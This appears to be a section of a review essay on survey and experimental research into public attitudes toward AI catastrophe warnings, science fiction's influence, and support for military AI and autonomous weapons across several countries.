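For her master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared fearful and hopeful warnings about AI, using a grant that paid for 1,200 American participants. She wrote three articles, all saying that AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping human control. One described only the dangers, another emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The study also had a control group.

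The fearful article raised the perceived risk of an existential catastrophe most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of the people who read the fearful article, 9% gave the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. That article would probably have had a larger effect if people had found it more credible.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance, so this doesn't establish that hope builds more support than fear. The most frightening article raised perceived risk the most, but the results suggest it had no advantage in building support for regulation.

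Roniger argues that this happened because people who read the hopeful article were more likely to think regulation would work. This fits the extended parallel process model, in which a warning needs a believable remedy. Still, people who felt more fear were more likely to support the agency.

The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. A pause and an agency that enforces good practice may appeal to people in different states of mind. Someone who believes that researchers are making progress has a reason to want the agency, but less reason to want a pause. "Support for AI policy" is therefore too broad to treat as a single outcome.

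Roniger wrote only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. She also acknowledged that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The explanations involving fear and credibility are based on correlations among readers, who may have differed in other ways.

### Why extinction messages can work and still come last

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to mobilise the public in favour of AI regulation. They wrote 18 short messages warning about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

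Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

Their method can't support that conclusion, because it measures which messages people prefer, not how much each message persuades them. Suppose a reader's willingness to sign a petition is 3 out of 10, and a message about extinction would raise it to 4, while a message about jobs would raise it to 6. An experiment with a control group would find that the extinction message works. In a contest between the two, she would pick jobs every time, and the extinction message would come last. One message must come last in such a contest, whether all 18 persuade people or none does.

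Hoes and Gilardi's results and the October ranking are therefore compatible. The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, but people still thought present harms more likely, and chose those harms when they had to rank the messages. The ranking is more useful to a campaigner choosing a single message, while the experiments are more useful to an editor who wonders whether a story about extinction will affect readers at all.

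The ranking also depends on how well each theme's three messages were written. Mental health scored poorly largely because people disliked one line, a first-person remark about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, with people choosing its messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 but was at or near the bottom in most demographic groups, so a single bad line is a less likely explanation for its low ranking.

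Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. They add a version of the dismissal hypothesis, that film images of killer robots make an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains". They concede that they lack direct evidence that the psychological theories apply to AI. Their test contained no pictures, but they suggest adding imagery to future tests.

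A message can also do well in a persuasion test because it exaggerates. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 Americans about AI. ITIF, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objected in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the pollsters had tested a political advertisement predicting that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure that ITIF said no credible research supported. The objection is fair as far as it goes, because a persuasion test measures whether people respond to a claim, and they may respond strongly to a false one.

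People who think an AI catastrophe is likely also rarely treat AI as a top priority. In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but nearly all of them left AI out of their two most important issues. Participants in the first round of Engagious' focus groups backed six safety policies, including incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to convince people of the extinction risk to win support for these measures, but they may need to if they want a pause.

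Saying that you would act on a message is also easier than acting on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two experiments, with 14,779 people, that tested whether chatbots could change attitudes and behaviour. The chatbots persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate money, but there was no evidence that the approaches that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most. Information helped change attitudes but had no detectable effect on actions. Although the experiments covered persuasion in general, they are a reason to distrust forecasts of protests or petitions based on ratings of concern.

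### After the survey ends

No published experiment appears to have questioned people again weeks after warning them about AI catastrophe. The Existential Risk Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but did not check whether the effects of its own news items lasted. The best evidence that a story about intelligent machines leaves a lasting impression still comes from Appel and colleagues' study, which used a friendly film about a household robot.

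Effects in surveys may also be much larger than those in daily life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) compared the two in November 2026. In a survey, a single open conversation with an AI assistant moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, ten times the effect of covert persuasion in the eight-week field experiment. The two treatments differed in more than their setting, so the ratio can't be used to estimate how much weaker the effect of news headlines is outside surveys. But survey participants have agreed to pay attention to one message and answer questions about it immediately, while newspaper readers see a warning about AI among dozens of other stories.

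## Surveys of audiences: films, news and concern

Most people have seen science fiction robots many times over several decades, rather than just once, as in an experiment. In the 1970s, the communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues proposed cultivation theory, which holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to think the real world resembles the one on screen. Later researchers applied the theory to single genres, because science fiction fans see different things from crime drama fans.

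Cultivation is much slower than priming, so a picture experiment that finds no effect is only weak evidence against it. Researchers usually test cultivation theory by asking people what they watch and what they think, then checking whether the answers are correlated.

### What a correlation can hide

If people who watch more science fiction also support AI more, the films may have persuaded them, or people who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction (self-selection). In the invented survey below of 1,000 technology enthusiasts and 1,000 other people, films have no effect on anyone.

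| | Enthusiasts | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular viewers | 420 of 600 support AI (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 500 of 800 (62.5%) |
| Other people | 280 of 400 (70%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 600 of 1,200 (50%) |

Within each group, viewers and non-viewers support AI equally, but viewers as a whole are 12.5 percentage points more supportive because more of them are enthusiasts. If the films lowered support among viewers by 5 points, the survey would still find 57.5% support among viewers and 50% among non-viewers. A researcher who treated this correlation as the films' effect would wrongly conclude that they raised support.

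Researchers can compare people with similar attitudes to technology, but only if they have measured those attitudes. They can also survey the same people twice and see whose opinions change. An existing liking for AI can't easily explain why someone's opinion later changed, although enthusiasts might have been warming to AI faster anyway.

### Technology news and science fiction

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, used the second method. They went back to the 1,936 Americans from the Terminator picture experiment of March 2020, and 1,205 of them answered again about six months later. The questions about developing, funding and banning AI and the 0-to-4 scale were the same.

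People who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than similar people who rarely followed it. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to the tone of the news. They found a social progress frame in 55% of 114 stories from those months and a Pandora's box frame in 33%. The explanation is plausible, but they asked only how often people followed technology news in general, so they don't know which stories people saw.

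Science-fiction viewing had no overall relation to changes in support for AI. By the published estimate, the most frequent viewers could plausibly have moved from 0.12 points further against it to 0.24 points further in favour than people who rarely watched. Six months is a short time for cultivation, and films that shaped opinions years earlier would not produce a new change. But viewing had no significant relation to support in the first round either, when answers would have reflected decades of films.

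Some combinations of habits did predict support. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support was 2.89 for regular science-fiction viewers and 2.30 for people who rarely watched. Among regular science-fiction viewers, it was 2.65 for those who rarely talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues and 1.77 for those who often did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news made frightening films seem exaggerated, while conversations focused on the most frightening ones. The researchers did not ask what people watched or talked about, so both suggestions are guesses. The three combinations they tested explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in support, and the predicted figures describe people at the extremes.

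In the first round, the survey also asked what came to mind first when people thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Another 56 mentioned a takeover or the end of the world. The most common answer by far, given by 554 people, was some version of "robots". Some of them may have been picturing a film robot without naming it. Even so, the Terminator was less prominent in these answers than among the students in Obozintsev's experiment who had mostly described threats to humanity.

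More people gave a Pandora's box answer (13%) than a social progress answer (9%), although social progress was the more common theme in the news. People who followed technology news were more likely to give either kind of answer. Frequent science-fiction viewers were not more likely to give either, but they were more likely to mention a film or series.

In February 2024, some of the same researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist: copying a human mind onto a computer, and transforming other planets so that people could live on them. This time, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive. For each step up a four-step viewing scale, support was 0.31 points higher for mind uploading and 0.16 points higher for transforming planets, on a scale from 0 to 4. Following science news was more strongly linked to support, at about 0.4 points per step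 for both technologies.

People who were more absorbed in science fiction also thought both technologies more likely to arrive. A broad version of the dismissal hypothesis would predict the opposite, that keen viewers dismiss technologies they have seen in films. But the survey questioned people only once, so self-selection could explain all of this. People who already find such technologies believable may get more absorbed in stories about them.

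### Why armed robots are different

Young and Carpenter found the opposite association for autonomous weapons. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose them. The findings may conflict partly because the studies measured viewing differently. Young and Carpenter asked about particular titles, including some about killer robots, while the later surveys asked how often people watched science fiction of any kind, so a regular viewer might have spent years watching the friendly android in *Star Trek*.

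The technologies also differ. People asked about "AI" can think of medicine or voice assistants, while a question about autonomous weapons requires them to think about killing. Films about murderous machines might affect only views of autonomous weapons, much as *The Hunger Games* seemed to affect views of rebellion but not trust in politicians.

A third explanation involves self-selection, and *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence for it. They surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving cars, robotic surgery, automated cyber defence and autonomous weapons. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more supportive of all of these except the weapons. Horowitz and colleagues had expected this exception, because ordinary people can ride in a self-driving car but have no everyday experience of an autonomous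 weapon. Most of what they know about such weapons comes from films, news and campaigns.

If science-fiction fans tend to know more about technology, their knowledge would raise their support for AI in general and could hide any fear the films had caused. It would not raise their support for weapons, so the fear would show in their answers about weapons. This explanation would reconcile the surveys, but it is a guess. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same people which films they have seen, how much they know about AI, and what they think of AI and autonomous weapons.

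### Stories of armed AI in four countries

Almost all of this evidence is American. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, surveyed about 500 people in each of France, India, Japan and the United States. The survey ran in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. It asked people whether they knew four kinds of story about AI in war:

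- dominance, in which AI produces smarter weapons that can attack or protect people
- uprising, in which a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators
- alienation, in which AI raises the question of what it means to be human
- gratification, in which AI becomes a friend, guardian or servant

Of the stories, dominance is the closest to autonomous weapons and uprising the closest to catastrophic AI risk. Dominance was the best-known story in all four countries and the one people most often said had influenced their thinking. Uprising came second for influence everywhere except Japan, where it had little influence. About a third of Japanese respondents (34%) said none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% of Indians. The questions were about war, which probably favoured dominance, the story about weapons.

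Bode and colleagues expected to find more stories particular to each country, especially in Japan, with its long tradition of robot characters. Some Japanese respondents mentioned anime, and more than a quarter of Indian respondents named local works, such as the films *Robot* and *2.0*. But these films share some of Hollywood's themes, including the robot uprising, and people in all four countries connected that story with English-language series such as *Terminator*.

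When people described their worries in their own words, many, especially Americans, feared that the wrong people would use AI or that it would malfunction. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may be less influential than many assume. The answers are some evidence against the misdirection hypothesis, because respondents worried more about misuse and malfunction than about a robot rebellion. However, the researchers interpreted the answers rather than analysing them statistically, and no single worry dominated.

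The survey also asked whether "portrayals of weaponised AI in popular culture" had influenced people's thinking about regulating such technologies. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% of Japanese respondents were unsure. These answers don't show how people were influenced. A film might lead one viewer to want strict laws and another to decide that laws would be useless against such machines.

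Many people could not explain their answers when a follow-up question asked them to, with "don't know" responses ranging from 42% in the United States to 76% in Japan. Another 15% of the Indian answers were unusable, including some that respondents had copied from websites or apparently generated with AI. Most people who gave a usable answer favoured regulation but did not attribute that view to films. One Japanese respondent wanted regulation because real AI might not work as flawlessly as AI does in popular culture, which is almost the reverse of the usual complaint about films. Bode and colleagues decline to make a firm judgement about whether the stories affect views on regulation, and their data would not support one.

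They also question how campaigners use opinion polls. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots have cited polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience, but many respondents in this survey seemed to know little about the subject. This is a good reason for caution about polls on detailed policy questions, but it weakens the moral claim less, because someone who doesn't know which armies have autonomous weapons can still object to machines deciding to kill.

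### Support for military AI in nine countries

The survey by Jungherr and colleagues has more recent and more precise figures. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

| Use of AI | Average of nine countries | Lowest | Highest |
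|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.04 (Finland) | 5.50 (China) |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 4.94 (UK) | 5.47 (China) |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.71 (UK) | 5.52 (China) |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 5.05 | 4.67 (UK) | 5.41 (China) |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.45 (UK) | 5.40 (China) |
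| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 3.89 (UK) | 5.06 (Taiwan) |

(The nine-country averages are calculated from the published national averages.)

The largest drop comes at the last step, when a machine kills without human intervention. Even this use scored above 4, the middle of the scale, everywhere except Britain. Jungherr and colleagues point out that their example was a defensive system on a battlefield, and that an attacking weapon would probably have been less popular.

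The averages may also be slightly too favourable, because people with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. The share of people who could not assess any of the six ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France.

The researchers then estimated how support varied with people's other attitudes, also measured from 1 to 7. Each figure below compares people who differ by one point on one attitude but match on the others and on age, gender, education and country.

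| One point higher on | Support for all six uses | Support for the fully autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI for society | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| Acceptance of military force | +0.17 | +0.09 |
| Confidence in international rules | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Risks of AI for society | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Moral objection to autonomous weapons | −0.01 | −0.13 |

Someone who rates AI's benefits at 6 instead of 3 would therefore be expected to rate their support for the six uses about 1.35 points higher (3 × 0.45). A moral objection three points stronger would make almost no difference to support for the six uses together, but would lower support for the fully autonomous system by about 0.4 points.

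The link with benefits and the finding that familiarity with AI does not increase support for autonomous weapons can both hold, because people can know AI well without expecting good things from it. An engineer, for example, may use AI every day and still not trust it to choose whom to kill.

In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive of military AI. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so nationality is a poor guide to a person's opinion.

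### Why would people who see more risk support military AI?

Before their survey, Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would support its military use less, but they found the reverse. One of their explanations is that people who think AI is dangerous may also think their country needs it as long as its enemies have it. This explanation fits the experiment in which Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons after learning that other countries were building them.

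Another explanation is that people who rate the risk as high see AI as important, not simply bad. Someone who knows a lot about AI may expect both great benefits and great dangers, and so want the armed forces to have it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because each person answered it only once.

The result is also limited to comparisons between people who see equal benefits in AI. Among them, those who see more risk are slightly more supportive of military AI, but this doesn't show that frightened people as a whole favour it. The national averages don't show that either. China had the lowest average rating of AI's risks and the highest support for the six uses, while Britain had the second-highest rating of risks and the lowest support.

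Some of the link may come from how people fill in questionnaires. Respondents rated benefits, risks and international rules by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the statement, which would make unrelated answers correlate. This habit could also help explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had predicted they would be less so. The researchers' statistical adjustments should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

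The risk score averages four worries: unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. Someone could score high mainly by worrying about jobs, so the result doesn't show that people who fear extinction want more military AI.

### Weapons and extinction in one questionnaire

Researchers have rarely studied the two subjects of the killer-robot dispute, weapons and threats to humanity, together. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reviewed 251 publications from 2011 to early 2025 and found 29 on security but almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities. In the nine-country questionnaire, however, the same people answered questions about both subjects. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 to 7, where a higher number means stronger agreement or, in the second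 column, a more favourable rating.

| Country | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate | Unchecked AI could threaten humanity's existence | We risk losing control over our lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.52 | 3.89 | 5.60 | 5.34 |
| Germany | 5.65 | 4.15 | 5.03 | 5.05 |
| Finland | 5.43 | 4.22 | 5.54 | 4.74 |
| United States | 5.15 | 4.31 | 5.59 | 5.27 |
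| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 5.65 | 5.31 |
| Italy | 5.73 | 4.65 | 4.85 | 5.12 |
| Spain | 5.71 | 4.87 | 5.40 | 5.19 |
| China | 4.98 | 4.98 | 4.89 | 4.20 |
| Taiwan | 5.36 | 5.06 | 5.33 | 5.11 |

The first two columns are hard to reconcile. Spanish respondents agreed strongly that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable, yet gave one such weapon 4.87 for appropriateness. They may make an exception for defence, or may not have recognised the "AI-controlled defence system" as the kind of weapon they had condemned. A poll could find that the public rejects autonomous weapons or that it tolerates them, depending on the question asked.

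The averages on humanity's existence are also high, but that statement was easy to agree with. In English it read "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity", and a person can accept that something could happen without worrying about it. Agreeing with the statement about weapons meant making a moral judgement. The American average was higher for existential threats (5.59) than for autonomous weapons (5.15), but this does not show that Americans worry more about extinction.

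Another problem is the German translation, in which uncontrolled AI development *will* pose an existential threat, a stronger claim than the "could" in the English, French, Italian and Spanish versions. This may partly explain why Germans agreed less than the British or the French, but it can't explain the low Italian figure.

None of these statements measured urgency or support for a particular policy, such as a treaty, ban or pause. Concern alone does not reliably indicate urgency, as the June 2026 poll of American voters showed for extinction.

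### Has opinion changed?

Ipsos polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Bode and colleagues cite, suggest that between 2018 and 2020 opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 48% to 59% in Japan, while support rose from 50% to 56% in India. In the United States, 55% were opposed in 2020.

Horowitz and colleagues found that American opposition to military uses of AI increased slightly between 2018 and 2020. They also cite a 2018 survey in which 30% of Americans supported developing AI for warfare, and 45% did if adversaries were developing it. That 15-point difference is larger than the two-year change in either Japan or India. An apparent shift in opinion between polls may therefore reflect only whether the question mentioned adversaries.

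Average support for AI rose slightly during 2020, from 2.57 to 2.66, among people whom Brewer and colleagues surveyed twice. The researchers can't attribute the rise to news about AI and the pandemic, because many participants had read warnings or looked at film robots just before giving their first answers.

Two major stories about military AI broke as the nine-country survey was ending. On 1 March 2026, the New York Times reported that talks had collapsed between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that wanted to restrict military uses of its systems. On 4 March, two days after the last interviews, the Washington Post described the role of Anthropic's AI in the American air campaign against Iran. Jungherr and colleagues mention that reports of civilian casualties in that campaign added to concern about algorithms in combat.

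Their figures therefore mostly describe opinion before these stories. Researchers could measure how far opinion has moved since by asking the same people the same questions again. To link any change to the news, they would also need to know who had followed the stories and whether those people's opinions had changed more than everyone else's.
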